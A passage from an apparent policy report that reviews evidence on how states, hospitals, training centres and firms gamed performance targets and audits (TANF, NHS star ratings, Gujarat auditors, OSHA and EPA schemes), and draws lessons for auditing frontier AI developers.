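By law, half of a state's welfare families must include someone who works or takes part in an approved activity such as job search or training, usually for 30 hours a week. The count leaves out most families in which only the children receive aid. For two-parent families the target is 90 per cent. A state that falls short can lose 5 per cent of its grant in the first year and up to 21 per cent if it keeps failing. The Congressional Budget Office expected states to miss the targets and accept the penalties. The Congressional Research Service's *Work Requirements* (2026) explains that most states instead met them, mainly by having fewer families on welfare.

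The caseload reduction credit made this possible. It lowers a state's target by one percentage point for every 1 per cent fall in its number of welfare families since a base year. *Temporary Assistance for Needy Families* (2010), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, gives the example of a state whose number of welfare families fell from 13 in the base year to 10. That 23 per cent fall cuts its target from 50 to 27 per cent, so the state passes with three of its ten families (30 per cent) working.

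The state would pass whether the three missing families had found jobs or lost their benefits. A state gets no credit for shrinking its caseload by tightening eligibility rules, but it does get credit if it shrinks the caseload by enforcing existing sanctions more aggressively, according to *TANF 101* (Lower-Basch and Burnside, 2026), a guide from CLASP, an advocacy group that wants to abolish work requirements.

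If a state's caseload halves, its target falls to zero. The number of families on welfare nationally fell from 5.1 million in 1994 to 1 million in 2024. In fiscal 2023, 41 states and territories had an effective target of zero. The table shows how this affected the results.

| State and target | Credit (points) | Effective target | Families who took part | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, all families, 2023 | 50.0 | 0% | 2.6% | Met |
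| California, all families, 2023 | 38.6 | 11.4% | 46.7% | Met |
| Idaho, all families, 2023 | 0 | 50% | 67.0% | Met |
| Oregon, all families, 2024 | 0 | 50% | 46.1% | Missed |
| Alabama, two-parent families, 2023 | 90.0 | 0% | 43.4% | Met |
| Maine, two-parent families, 2023 | 0 | 90% | 87.7% | Missed |

The last column alone makes Florida look better than Oregon. A zero target doesn't prove that a state has stopped trying, since many states without a target still require nearly all adult recipients to take part. But in every year of TANF, at most 30 per cent of adult recipients without an ordinary job took part in job preparation, the main concern of the earlier trials.

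The House committee that defended the credit wanted states to move away from measuring participation and towards measuring what it called "a true outcome", a fall in welfare dependency. It wrongly assumed that a smaller caseload meant less need for welfare.

### Relabelled spending, small cheques and families moved elsewhere

By fiscal 2002 the target was already zero in 21 states, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2017 report *Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF)*. Congress responded by moving the base year from 1995 to 2005, so states lost credit for the steep falls of the 1990s. In fiscal 2007, the first year of the new rule, 12 states missed the target for all families, compared with no more than one in any of the previous six years. The states then made more use of other rules.

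One of these was a federal regulation from 1999, which increases the credit of a state that spends more of its own money on TANF's purposes than the law requires. Only Delaware had claimed the increase before the base year changed, but 32 states did so in fiscal 2007, and 22 of the 39 states that met their targets that year would otherwise have missed them. Some states counted spending on after-school programmes and juvenile justice services. GAO did not establish whether this spending was new. The Administration for Children and Families, which runs TANF, thinks much of the later spending was not. Its *TANF and Work* (2026) reports that state spending claimed under the programme rose from 11.4 billion dollars in 2005 to 22 billion in 2025, largely because states found existing programmes that qualified. AI developers could relabel existing work in the same way to claim Arbel's proposed tax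 credit for safety research.

Several states also pay a small monthly supplement to low-income working families, many of whom were never on regular welfare. The payment counts as welfare, so the state can count these families as welfare families with jobs. In an invented example, a state has 10,000 welfare families, of whom 2,000 work, and no credit, so its rate is 20 per cent. If it sends 10 dollars a month to 6,000 working families, it has 8,000 working families out of 16,000 and reaches the 50 per cent target without anyone having found a job. The payments cost 720,000 dollars a year, while the first-year penalty for missing the target would be up to 5 million dollars on a grant of 100 million.

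The supplement has a drawback besides its expense, because the extra families raise the caseload and so reduce any credit. Even so, California began paying 10 dollars a month on a large scale, and the national share of adult welfare recipients with jobs, which had stayed between 20 and 25 per cent from 2000 to 2013, jumped to 38 per cent in fiscal 2015. In a companion brief, the Administration for Children and Families calculates that 8 per cent of TANF families in fiscal 2024 had someone working enough hours to count, or 19 per cent under a broader definition that includes the token payments.

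States can also leave families who are unlikely to find work out of the calculation by supporting them entirely from state funds. In GAO's example, 5 of 15 families work, or 33 per cent. If the state moves four of the non-working families to a state-only programme, the rate rises to 5 of 11, or 45 per cent. By 2010, 29 states ran such programmes. Nearly all used them for two-parent families, and 14 used them for families with serious obstacles to work. States had earlier put such families in separate programmes that still counted towards their federal spending requirement. When Congress brought those programmes into the calculation, the states switched to money outside the federal rules.

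The move can help families. Oregon used its own money for families with a disabled parent, and helped them apply for disability benefits instead of pushing them into activities they couldn't manage. But the participation rate rises by the same amount whether a state moves a family to help it or to avoid dealing with it.

### Using the rules and breaking them

All these practices were legal, and most of the figures behind them were accurate. The California parents who received supplements, for example, did have jobs. A 2005 GAO review, however, found that some states reported the hours recipients were scheduled to work instead of the hours they had worked. Those reports were inaccurate, although federal rules at the time left so much to the states that this may have been laxity rather than fraud.

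In the earlier calculation about faking a safety report, the developer's choice depended on *q*, the chance that an audit exposes the falsehood. When the conduct is legal and the report is true, there is no falsehood to expose, so even auditing every file would change nothing, and the regulator has to change the rule instead.

Congress responded to the inaccurate hours by requiring states to verify them, which took a lot of staff time. A study of employment counsellors in Minnesota, cited by Lower-Basch and Burnside, found that they spent 53 per cent of their TANF time on documentation and 47 per cent on helping people. Texas avoids much of this work by reporting only hours in ordinary jobs, which it can check against administrative data, so its reported rate leaves out recipients' other activities.

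### The 2023 reform

The Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023 moved the base year again, to 2015, and excluded families who receive less than 35 dollars a month in certain state-funded payments. Both changes took effect in October 2025. In its proposed regulation, *Work Participation Rate Calculation Changes*, the Department of Health and Human Services (2026) estimates that about five states still use small payments and that about a dozen have used them at some time. It expects that some may raise the payment to 35 dollars. In the invented example, that would cost 2.52 million dollars a year, still about half the penalty. The department also reads the exclusion as covering only payments from separate state programmes, so a family receiving 10 dollars from the main TANF programme would apparently still count.

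The new base year has barely reduced the number of states with a zero target. The Administration for Children and Families estimates that 37 states will have one in fiscal 2026, compared with 39 in fiscal 2024. The department doesn't expect more states to face penalties, and it seldom collects them. Of about 85 penalties it assessed for 2013 to 2019, fewer than 15 had cost a state any money by April 2026, because states can avoid payment by completing a corrective plan. States still work hard to pass, partly because failure is politically embarrassing, but the threat of penalties mostly pushes them towards the cheapest way of passing.

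The Act also requires all states to report how many former recipients have jobs in the second quarter after leaving welfare, how many still have them in the fourth, and how much they earn. In a pilot, the federal government will judge five states on outcomes like these instead of the participation rate. The first five states, chosen in late 2024, lost their places the following March when the new administration decided to restart the pilot, according to the Administration for Children and Families' *Welfare Pilot Projects to Start Anew* (2025). Arizona, Iowa, Nebraska, Ohio and Virginia replaced them.

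The new pilots run for six years from October 2025. Arizona DES's *Arizona to Spearhead Workforce Pilot for TANF Participants* (2025), a state press release, explains that the first year is for collecting baseline data and negotiating targets, and the rest are for measuring performance against them. States therefore had some reason to look weak in the first year. Results will take years, and the Congressional Research Service warns that outcome measures can distort behaviour too, as they had already done in American job training.

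### Job-training awards

Until 2000, the Job Training Partnership Act of 1982 funded local centres that trained poor and unemployed people. States gave extra money to centres that met standards for results such as the share of trainees who had a job when they left the programme. Within limits, centres decided when a trainee had officially left. *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* (Courty and Marschke, 2004) found that centres timed these departures to increase their awards.

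Suppose a centre must place 60 per cent of its trainees. It has 100 who have finished their courses, and 55 of them have jobs. If it records them all as leaving, it fails. If it keeps ten of the jobless trainees enrolled until the next year, it reports 55 out of 90, or 61 per cent, and collects the award. A centre certain to fail, or to pass easily, would instead record as many jobless trainees as leaving as it could, so that they would not count against it the next year. Courty and Marschke also found that the gaming took resources away from training and reduced its effect on trainees' earnings.

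Critics had worried more about *cream-skimming*, which means choosing easy cases so that results look better. *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2002) used data from a large randomized trial of the training and found that the gains or losses from cream-skimming were small. The bigger problem was that centres were judged on trainees' jobs and wages soon after the programme, which were only weakly, and sometimes negatively, related to the training's long-term effect. A trainee who would have found work anyway counted as a success, because a centre's award did not depend on the difference it had made.

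Staff motivation also affected admissions. In *What Do Bureaucrats Do?* (1996), Heckman, Smith and Taber found that staff at a centre in Corpus Christi, Texas, tended to accept the least employable applicants, even though this hurt the centre's results. Their commitment to helping the people who most needed it outweighed the award, but this is evidence from only one centre. Centres could also influence their results without turning anyone away, for example through timing.

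### Paying more for harder cases

The British government tried to prevent cream-skimming by paying contractors more for groups of people with poorer job prospects. Its Work Programme, which took on long-term unemployed people from 2011 to 2017, paid private and charitable contractors mainly for keeping participants in work for several months. It grouped participants by the benefit they received, and the maximum payment per person ranged from about 3,800 pounds for a young job seeker to about 13,700 pounds for some people who had long been on sickness benefits.

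The higher prices did not achieve what the government wanted. In *The Work Programme* (2014), the National Audit Office found that contractors planned to spend 54 per cent less on each harder-to-help participant than they had promised in their bids. After a poor start, the programme's overall results were about as good as those of earlier schemes. In *Creaming and Parking in Quasi-Marketised Welfare-to-Work Schemes* (2015), Carter and Whitworth concluded that contractors concentrated on people close to getting a job and "parked" the rest with minimal help.

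Benefit categories predict people's chances of finding work only roughly. A contractor that interviews two people from the same category soon learns which one is likelier to find a job, but it receives the same payment for placing either. Even a large payment gives it little reason to help someone it expects not to place. If a regulator paid developers more for work on harder safety problems, they would have a similar advantage, because they would know better than the regulator which of those problems were nearly solved.

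### Hospital star ratings

Between 2001 and 2005 the English health service gave each hospital trust, the body that runs one or more hospitals, a public rating from zero to three stars. The rating depended heavily on a few key targets, most of them about waiting times. Trusts with three stars were rewarded with "earned autonomy", which meant less supervision and more freedom over spending. Chief executives of trusts with no stars risked dismissal, and six of the twelve in that position in the first year lost their jobs. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, call the system "targets and terror" and examine whether the reported improvements were real.

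Much of the improvement seems to have been real. In 2002, 23 per cent of patients in emergency departments stayed more than four hours. In the spring of 2004 the official figure was 5.3 per cent. Since 1996, ambulance services had had a target of reaching 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but some managed only about 40 per cent. Within a year of the target beginning to affect their star ratings, even the worst reached about 70 per cent. *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) found that long waits for planned treatment also fell in England compared with Scotland, which did not have the same regime.

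Bevan and Hood also found several kinds of gaming. Some emergency departments brought in extra staff or cancelled operations while officials were measuring their waiting times. Others kept patients in ambulances outside the door, because the four-hour clock started only when they came in. About a third of ambulance services "corrected" their response times, and the records of some show a suspicious cluster of calls answered in just under eight minutes. In 2004–05 official figures showed that 96 per cent of emergency patients left within four hours, but only 77 per cent of patients in an independent survey said they had.

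The most serious harm came from neglecting work that no target covered. A hospital in Bristol met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, and at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result. This is the multitask problem in the builder example, except that the hospital did improve on the measured task, since new patients saw a doctor sooner.

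Bevan and Hood divide organisations under targets into four types. "Saints" report their own failures. "Honest triers" neither volunteer bad news nor falsify anything. "Reactive gamers" share the broad goals but game the system when they have a reason and an opportunity, and "rational maniacs" reject the goals and manipulate the data to hide what they do. A regime that awards stars and dismisses managers can push honest triers towards gaming, since an honest manager may lose her job while a neighbouring trust that adjusts its figures gains more freedom. Among other remedies, Bevan and Hood suggest auditing more thoroughly and making it harder to predict what officials will measure and when.

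### When the payments stopped

A payment scheme for British family doctors provides a test of what happens when rewards end. From 2004 the Quality and Outcomes Framework paid practices for meeting standards such as controlling patients' blood pressure and recording that they had given smoking advice. At first these payments could make up about a quarter of a practice's income. In 2014 the English health service stopped paying for many of the standards.

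*Quality of Care in the United Kingdom after Removal of Financial Incentives* (Minchin and colleagues, 2018) used the records of 2,819 English practices from 2010 to 2017 to compare 12 standards that lost their payments with six that kept them. In the first year after the payments ended, recorded performance on all 12 fell below what earlier trends predicted, while performance on the other six changed little. The largest fall, 62 percentage points, was in lifestyle advice for patients with high blood pressure.

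Doctors may have kept giving the advice but stopped recording it, or the earlier records may have overstated how much advice patients received. Minchin and colleagues think changes in recording explain part of the decline. But laboratory tests, whose results are recorded automatically, also became less common, so some care seems to have stopped.

The data can't confirm whether this was crowding out, because they begin six years after the payments did. Doctors may have ended up doing less than they did before 2004, or they may merely have returned to their old habits. Either way, a government that rewarded AI developers for safety tests for ten years and then stopped should not expect the tests to continue at the same rate.

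### Taking the measurement away from the measured

The careers of Chinese city officials depended partly on air quality, and local staff collected and reported the readings. *Effortless Perfection* (Ghanem and Zhang, 2014) found that about half of the cities it studied reported suspiciously few days just above the official limit for clean air. As a remedy, from 2012 the central government installed automatic monitors that sent readings directly to Beijing.

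*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared reported pollution just before and just after 654 monitors became automatic. Reported concentrations of PM10, a type of particle pollution, rose by 35 per cent at once and stayed higher. Satellite readings show no matching jump in actual pollution, so the earlier reports had been too low. After the change, people also searched online more often for face masks and air filters, which suggests that the false figures had left them poorly protected.

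The air-quality monitors stopped one kind of gaming but encouraged others. In Xi'an, a court jailed officials in 2017 for stuffing cotton gauze into the sampling equipment. Some cities sprayed water around the monitoring stations, which cleaned the air there but not where most people lived.

The remedy also works only for physical quantities, and no instrument measures how safe an AI model is. A regulator could still use equipment to check some facts instead of relying on the developer, such as how much computing a training run used or whether someone changed a test log afterwards.

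### A typology of gaming

The cases above fall into eight kinds. The last column gives an invented equivalent for an AI developer.

| Kind of gaming | Example | Is the report true? | Equivalent for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowering the standard | Caseload credit cuts a state's target to zero | Yes | Weakening its safety framework before a release that would have broken it |
| Relabelling | Existing state spending counted as extra | Usually | Booking ordinary product work as safety research |
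| Choosing the cases | Small cheques to working families; hard cases moved to state funds; "parking" | Yes | Reporting on the model version that scores best |
| Choosing the time | Jobless trainees kept on the books; extra hospital staff in the measured period | Yes | Testing before the upgrades that add dangerous abilities |
| Depressing the baseline | Possible in the first year of the TANF pilots | Yes | Holding back precautions until the comparison year is over |
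| Neglecting unmeasured work | Delayed follow-up for eye patients | Yes | Moving staff from open-ended investigation to required tests |
| Improving only the measured spot | Water sprayed around air monitors | Yes | Training a model on the test questions |
| Falsifying or tampering | "Corrected" ambulance times; gauze in monitors | No | Altering test logs or leaving out failed runs |

An audit that compares reports with records is most useful against falsification. Other kinds of gaming mostly leave accurate records, so a regulator has to fix the definition, make the timing or content of its checks harder to predict, or measure something that the developer gains nothing by improving, as the survey of emergency patients did. Finding one case of gaming doesn't prove that a regime has failed. In that survey, 77 per cent of patients reported leaving within four hours, which was well below the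 official figure but still a large majority.

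## Studies of companies under safety and environmental incentives

Companies can often choose whether to join a scheme that rewards good conduct, whereas American states must work under their federal welfare targets. Because members volunteer, the value of a study of such a scheme depends on which companies it compares them with.

### Flags in place of inspections

The flag for safe workplaces that Arbel cites comes from the Voluntary Protection Programs, which the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has run since 1982. OSHA stops routine inspections of a workplace that joins, although inspectors still come after a death, a serious injury or a worker's complaint. In return, the workplace must run a thorough safety system, keep its injury rate below its industry's average and report the rate every year. Membership grew from 1,039 sites in 2003 to 2,174 in 2008.

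The low injury rates that Arbel cites are also OSHA's main evidence for the scheme. But a site needs a below-average rate to join, so members' low rates partly reflect the entry rule. GAO's *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009) notes that OSHA had never compared members with similar sites outside the scheme. The rates were also doubtful, because at 35 per cent of the sampled sites with data, the rate the site reported differed from the one OSHA's staff recorded on a visit. One site reported a rate of zero when the true figure was 1.7 injuries per 100 workers.

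GAO also looked at the 30 member sites where workers died between January 2003 and August 2008. OSHA left 17 of them in the scheme until their next scheduled review, including one that had three separate fatal incidents. Another kept its place in the top tier although inspectors found seven serious violations after a death. Of the other 13 sites, five were given one-year conditional status, five withdrew, and three cases were still open.

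OSHA's staff had a reason to be lenient, because head office gave each region a yearly target for new members. Expelling a member also makes an agency look less successful if it measures success by membership. For fiscal 2007 the targets totaled 285 sites, and the regions approved 258. In 2008 OSHA also relaxed the injury-rate requirement.

The members' association replied that proper funding would solve the problems GAO had found. EHS Today's *VPPPA supports GAO recommendations for VPP* reports that the association also pointed to a more favourable GAO review from 2004, in which employers and workers at nine sites described fewer injuries and better relations with OSHA. These accounts deserve some weight, but they come only from members. OSHA accepted the criticism of its management, and Barab (2009), in *Improving Administration of the Voluntary Protection Programs*, instructed the regional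 offices to tighten their procedures.

### Performance Track and the outgoing company

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) modelled its Performance Track on OSHA's scheme and ran it from 2000 to 2009. A member had to keep a clean legal record, manage its environmental effects systematically and talk to its neighbours. It chose two to four goals beyond what the law required and had three years to reach them. EPA offered publicity, lighter paperwork and a low priority for routine inspections. But state agencies carry out most inspections, and only 11 of 57 states and territories gave members the lower priority. Most members received little beyond EPA's seal of approval, so the programme mainly tests recognition and provides less evidence about lighter supervision.

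The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Performance Track Could Improve Program Design and Management to Ensure Value* (2007) examined a random sample of 40 members of Performance Track. Of the 30 that had completed a three-year cycle, only two had met all their goals. EPA replied that the goals were deliberately ambitious and that the 30 sites had met half of their 118 goals, which it considered a success. Members in the sample had improved on their starting points by an average of 16 per cent. But members reported only on the goals they had picked, so EPA could not tell whether they were neglecting something else.

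The inspectors then compared members with their industries' averages. Of the 35 sites with an inspection record, 22 had no compliance problems and 13 did worse than average on at least one measure. Of the 27 that reported toxic releases, 22 released less than average. Releasing less than average may not show leadership in an industry where a few plants cause most of the pollution. If nine of an industry's ten plants each release 10 tonnes and the other releases 110, the average is 20 tonnes, and nine plants are below it.

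Matched comparisons are a stricter test. In *Performance Track's Postmortem*, Coglianese and Nash (2014) studied pairs of similar facilities inside and outside the programme and surveyed a larger group of members and non-members. They found no evidence that members outperformed comparable facilities. Members differed mainly in valuing government recognition more and seeking contact with officials and community groups more readily. In *Promoting Self-Governance via Public Recognition*, they call such facilities "extroverted" and report that OSHA's scheme had much the same limits.

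They also argue that an agency offering a larger reward has to demand more paperwork and proof from applicants, and that these demands put companies off faster than the reward attracts them. Performance Track admitted only 783 facilities in its lifetime. EPA also enforced the programme's membership rules weakly. By August 2006 it had never asked a facility to leave because of legal violations, although its database listed 20 members with significant violations. The Obama administration closed the programme in 2009. RAND's *An Assessment of the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency's National Environmental Performance Track* (2010) judged the programme's success mixed and urged EPA to keep looking for new approaches.

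### Self-regulation by the chemical industry

American chemical companies set up Responsible Care in 1989, after the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India had killed thousands of people and damaged the industry's reputation. Their trade association required every member to adopt ten principles and six codes covering more than 100 management practices. The codes specified what kinds of systems a company had to have, but each company set its own pollution targets, much as developers write their own safety frameworks under today's AI laws. Chief executives signed an annual self-assessment that nobody outside the company checked, and the association had expelled no one for falling short.

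King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of the Responsible Care program with other American chemical companies between 1987 and 1996. Their data covered about 1,500 companies, of which 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted each toxic release by how dangerous the chemical was, then scored each plant by the gap between its actual releases and those expected for its size and line of business.

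The companies that volunteered were dirtier, larger and better known than others in the same lines of business. Dirty companies usually have the most room to improve cheaply, so the scheme should have looked more effective than it was. Yet King and Lenox found no evidence that members improved faster than non-members, and on their relative measure members improved more slowly. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) studied plants from 1988 to 2001. After allowing for the differences between volunteers and others, they estimated that members' plants increased their toxic pollution by about 16 per cent relative to comparable plants.

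King and Lenox argue that membership made it harder for outsiders to single out the worst polluters, because every member could claim the same credential. Alternatively, members might have passed good practice on to suppliers and customers outside the scheme, which would hide a real benefit. The study also measures toxic releases but not accidents, which the codes covered too, so it may have missed improvements there.

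The industry replied in The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that it had since replaced the old codes and added a security programme with outside verification. In the same article, Lenox agreed that the industry as a whole had become cleaner, but attributed this mainly to public pressure and more efficient production.

After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators created an institute to inspect one another's plants. King and Lenox note that it twice passed its findings to the federal regulator, which in one case ordered a plant to shut down. The chemical association had no such backing from a regulator, and competition law limits how far rivals may punish each other. The same law could obstruct the pledges that Han and his colleagues modelled if AI developers enforced them without a public body.

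### Leniency for companies that report themselves

Since 1995 the EPA has reduced penalties for companies that find, promptly report and correct their own violations. It can waive the punitive part of the fine if the company found the violation through systematic audits, and it cuts that part by 75 per cent if the company found it some other way. It can still recover the money the company saved by breaking the rule.

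Under the compliance condition, a company that cares only about cost will accept such an offer if reporting a fault is cheaper than the expected cost of hiding it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fault costs 5 million dollars to fix, and that a company caught hiding it must pay for the repair plus a 90 million dollar fine. With a full waiver of the fine, reporting costs 5 million, which is cheaper than hiding if the chance of detection is above 5.3 per cent. With a 75 per cent discount, reporting costs 27.5 million and is cheaper only if the chance is above 28.9 per cent. A regulator that rarely inspects will therefore receive few reports, even if its offer is generous.

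Short and Toffel found this pattern in American industry. In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), they report that facilities were more likely to disclose violations after a recent inspection or enforcement action. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), they track facilities covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 and compare those that promised to police themselves with similar ones that did not. Promises led to better compliance where regulators closely watched the facility and its competitors, but were less likely to do so where the company had promised under an explicit threat of penalties or had a poor record.

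The finding about explicit threats looks like crowding out, since companies that came forward unprompted behaved better afterwards, but the threatened companies may have been worse to begin with, because regulators send threats to industries where they suspect trouble. Short and Toffel could match facilities on their records, but not on things such as the arrival of a conscientious manager. Their 2011 study found that regulators inspected self-reporting facilities less often afterwards and that the facilities' compliance still improved, so the lighter supervision seems to have been safe, at least for these companies.

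### Inspections, penalties and bad publicity

Inspectors usually go where they expect problems, so inspected companies often look worse than others. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) avoided this bias by studying a period when California's workplace-safety agency chose some inspections in dangerous industries at random. They compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not selected. Injuries fell by 9.4 per cent at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 per cent. They found no detectable loss of jobs or sales, and inspected companies were no more likely to close.

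Employers could have produced the fall by discouraging injury claims. The larger drop in costs makes this less likely, since a serious injury is harder to hide than a sprain. The study can't separate the effect of a fine from that of advice or attention alone, because an inspection may bring all three.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat was less encouraging. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2018) worked with the state's pollution regulator to increase inspections at a random group of factories. These factories were more than twice as likely as the others to be inspected but did not significantly reduce their average pollution. The regulator reserved its costly penalties for extreme polluters, and its officials already knew where to find most of them. The extra inspections mostly uncovered smaller breaches, which rarely led to more than a warning. In the compliance condition,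 the experiment raised *p* for offences with a very low *F*.

Publicizing a penalty can improve compliance at other workplaces. In 2009 OSHA began issuing press releases about workplaces it had fined more than a set amount, usually about $40,000. In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) compared what happened near workplaces fined just above and just below that amount, which were otherwise much alike. After a press release, nearby workplaces in the same industry complied better, and Johnson estimates that OSHA would have needed 210 more inspections to achieve the same improvement. Employers seem to have feared how their own workers would react.

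### Bonuses for low injury counts

Many employers reward staff when a team or plant goes a certain time without a reported injury. Workers can earn the reward by taking more care or by keeping quiet about an injury. Colleagues also put pressure on them to keep quiet, because one report may lose everyone the reward. In *Better OSHA Guidance Needed on Safety Incentive Programs* (2012), GAO estimated from a national survey that 22 per cent of American manufacturers had schemes based on injury rates, and 14 per cent had schemes that rewarded conduct such as suggesting improvements.

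The direct evidence that safety incentives lead to under-reporting is weaker than often assumed. GAO found only six studies of safety incentives, and the two that examined reporting found no link between incentives and under-reporting. The experts GAO interviewed still thought that schemes based on injury rates could discourage reporting. In 2009, some workers at sites in OSHA's flag scheme had told GAO that managers used the scheme's injury-rate requirement to press them not to report injuries. OSHA later barred members of the scheme from running incentive programmes that focus on injury rates.

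Pransky and colleagues (1999) questioned 110 workers at three plants whose managers were aiming for no reported injuries. Fewer than 5 per cent had officially reported a work-related injury or illness in the past year, but 30 per cent said they had lost working time or been restricted in what they could do because of one. The study did not compare these plants with others that lacked such a goal, and workers often leave injuries unreported for other reasons, such as fear of losing their usual job.

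An AI developer that tied managers' bonuses to a low number of safety incidents would take the same risk. Laws such as California's rely on staff noticing an incident and passing it on. A bonus for reporting near misses would be safer.

Fuel consumption ratings for cars are a closer parallel to a test score. European governments tied taxes and emissions limits to a car's fuel consumption in a laboratory test. Reynaert and Sallee (2021) compared the official figures with the fuel that Dutch drivers actually used, and found that the gap widened sharply after governments tightened these policies. Much of the official improvement did not occur in actual driving. They add that buyers may still have gained, because gaming the test is cheaper than real engineering and kept car prices down. That argument leaves out the people harmed by exhaust or climate change.

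### Tax cuts for research spending

Arbel's proposed tax credit resembles existing rewards for research. China cut the corporate tax rate from 25 to 15 per cent for companies that spent more than a set share of their sales on research, ranging from 3 per cent for large companies to 6 per cent for small ones. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) compared companies' research spending around these thresholds with the smooth pattern expected without them.

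Many companies reported research spending just above the threshold, and their administrative costs dropped abruptly at the same point. Chen and colleagues estimate that 24 per cent of the reported research was relabelled costs and the rest was genuine. The reward therefore did work, though the government paid for more research than it got. The researchers conclude that where relabelling is common, a reward for passing a threshold is better value than an ordinary credit on every unit of spending.

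### India's 2 per cent rule

An Indian law in force since April 2014 provides the best evidence on whether a legal minimum weakens a company's voluntary efforts. It covers companies whose net worth, turnover or profit is above a set level, which for profit was 50 million rupees a year. They must spend at least 2 per cent of their average profit over the previous three years on social causes such as education or health. At first, a company that spent less only had to explain why, but later it could be fined.

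Dharmapala and Khanna (2018) compared companies covered by the law with smaller ones just outside it, before and after it took effect. Covered companies increased their social spending. The increase came from those that had been spending less than 2 per cent of profit, while large companies that had been spending more cut back. On this pattern, a company with a profit of 1 billion rupees that used to give 30 million would have moved towards 20 million.

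The cut is consistent with crowding out. Managers who had given out of conviction may have come to see the spending as a tax, and nobody volunteers to overpay a tax. But the study records money and not motives, and at least four other explanations fit:

- A company could no longer distinguish itself by giving 2 per cent, so generosity had become a more expensive way to earn a reputation. This is Bénabou and Tirole's reputational effect, and Rajgopal and Tantri (2023) favour it in their own study of the rule.
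- Managers may have read 2 per cent as the government's view of a fair contribution.
- Some companies may have spent over 2 per cent only because of an unusually generous or unprofitable year, and would have returned to normal anyway. The smaller companies outside the law are an imperfect check on this, because every company above the thresholds came under it.
- The law excluded spending that benefits only a company's own staff, so some companies may have stopped counting such spending without stopping the spending itself.

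A rule that sets the minimum below what the best companies already do can lead them to do less. A government that required AI developers to spend a fixed share of revenue on safety would need to know what the most careful developers already spend. It could also ask each developer not to fall below its own past level, but some might first cut their spending to lower that level.

### Changing who pays the auditor

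Factories in Gujarat with a high potential for pollution must hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and send the results to the state regulator. Factories used to choose their own auditors and negotiate the fee, so an auditor who reported bad results risked losing the client. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, tested a different arrangement over two years with 473 factories, assigning about half to it by lottery.

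| Feature | Usual system | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The factory chose | Random assignment |
| Payment | The factory paid a negotiated fee | A central pool paid a fixed fee |
| Checks on readings | No routine checks | Independent technicians repeated a random sample |
| Pay for accuracy | None | Added in the second year |

The fixed fee was high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements. Under the usual system, competition had pushed many fees below that cost, so auditors could lose money on an honest audit.

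The back-checks, as Duflo and her colleagues call the repeated readings, were both part of the treatment and a way to measure actual pollution. Technicians went to the same chimney or outflow soon after the auditor and took the reading again. For research purposes, they also did this at factories under the usual system. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of those factories exceeded the limit for particles, while the repeated readings showed that 59 per cent did. The auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit, like the ambulance times in England.

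Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to pass a reading that broke the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully for the factories in the new arrangement, so the false reports came from the incentives and not from a lack of skill. Pollution from those factories fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group, mostly at the plants that had polluted the most and faced the greatest risk of action by the regulator.

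The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't separate the effects of random assignment, back-checks and the higher fee. A study of supplier factories by Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) offers separate support for changing how auditors are paid. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when they had audited the same factory before. However, suppliers were not randomly assigned to payment methods, so other differences may have contributed.

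Gujarat's old system resembles the one in California's new audit law. That law's ban on fees that depend on the audit's result would probably not have prevented the false readings in Gujarat.

### Applying the findings to a handful of developers

Most of these studies average over hundreds of workplaces, while a frontier AI regulator might oversee ten companies. It could not learn much by inspecting only five of them, chosen at random. It could instead inspect every company and randomly choose which model versions to retest and which promises in a safety framework to check. Developers would then face the same uncertainty that Californian employers faced.

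Random assignment of auditors is also less effective when few firms can do the audits. If only three could test frontier models, each developer would get the same auditor about one year in three, and that auditor might hope for other work from the developer in between. Central payment and back-checks don't have this weakness, but a back-check requires the thing measured to stay the same between two visits. A factory chimney does, but a developer may have updated its model, so the developer would have to preserve the exact version the auditor tested, along with its settings and safeguards.

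Relative standards work poorly in a small sector. OSHA could at least compare a paper mill with hundreds of others, but an average over six AI developers shifts whenever one of them has a bad year. Removing a member would also be harder. OSHA hesitated to expel single sites from a scheme of more than 2,000, and an agency that had certified six famous companies would attract far more attention by expelling one. Bad publicity, however, should work well as a penalty in such a small sector.

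Leniency for self-reporting works better than fixed tests when measures change quickly, because developers can report problems that the tests' designers did not anticipate. The American evidence suggests that such reports come mainly from companies that expect inspections, so regulators would also need technical staff who can find problems unaided. Rules about management systems, like the chemical industry's codes, also remain applicable as technology changes, but a company can satisfy them without improving anything.

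An industry body might keep its standards current more easily than a legislature. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* lists forums for negotiating new rules, outside pressure and impartial checks among the features of successful schemes. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, explains that failing to self-regulate often harms a whole industry. Frontier AI developers therefore have a motive to self-regulate, because a disaster at one of them could bring harsh laws for all. But they compete for the same customers and staff, whereas American nuclear operators mostly sold power in separate territories and could share safety lessons without helping a competitor.

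## How AI developers have gamed reported measures

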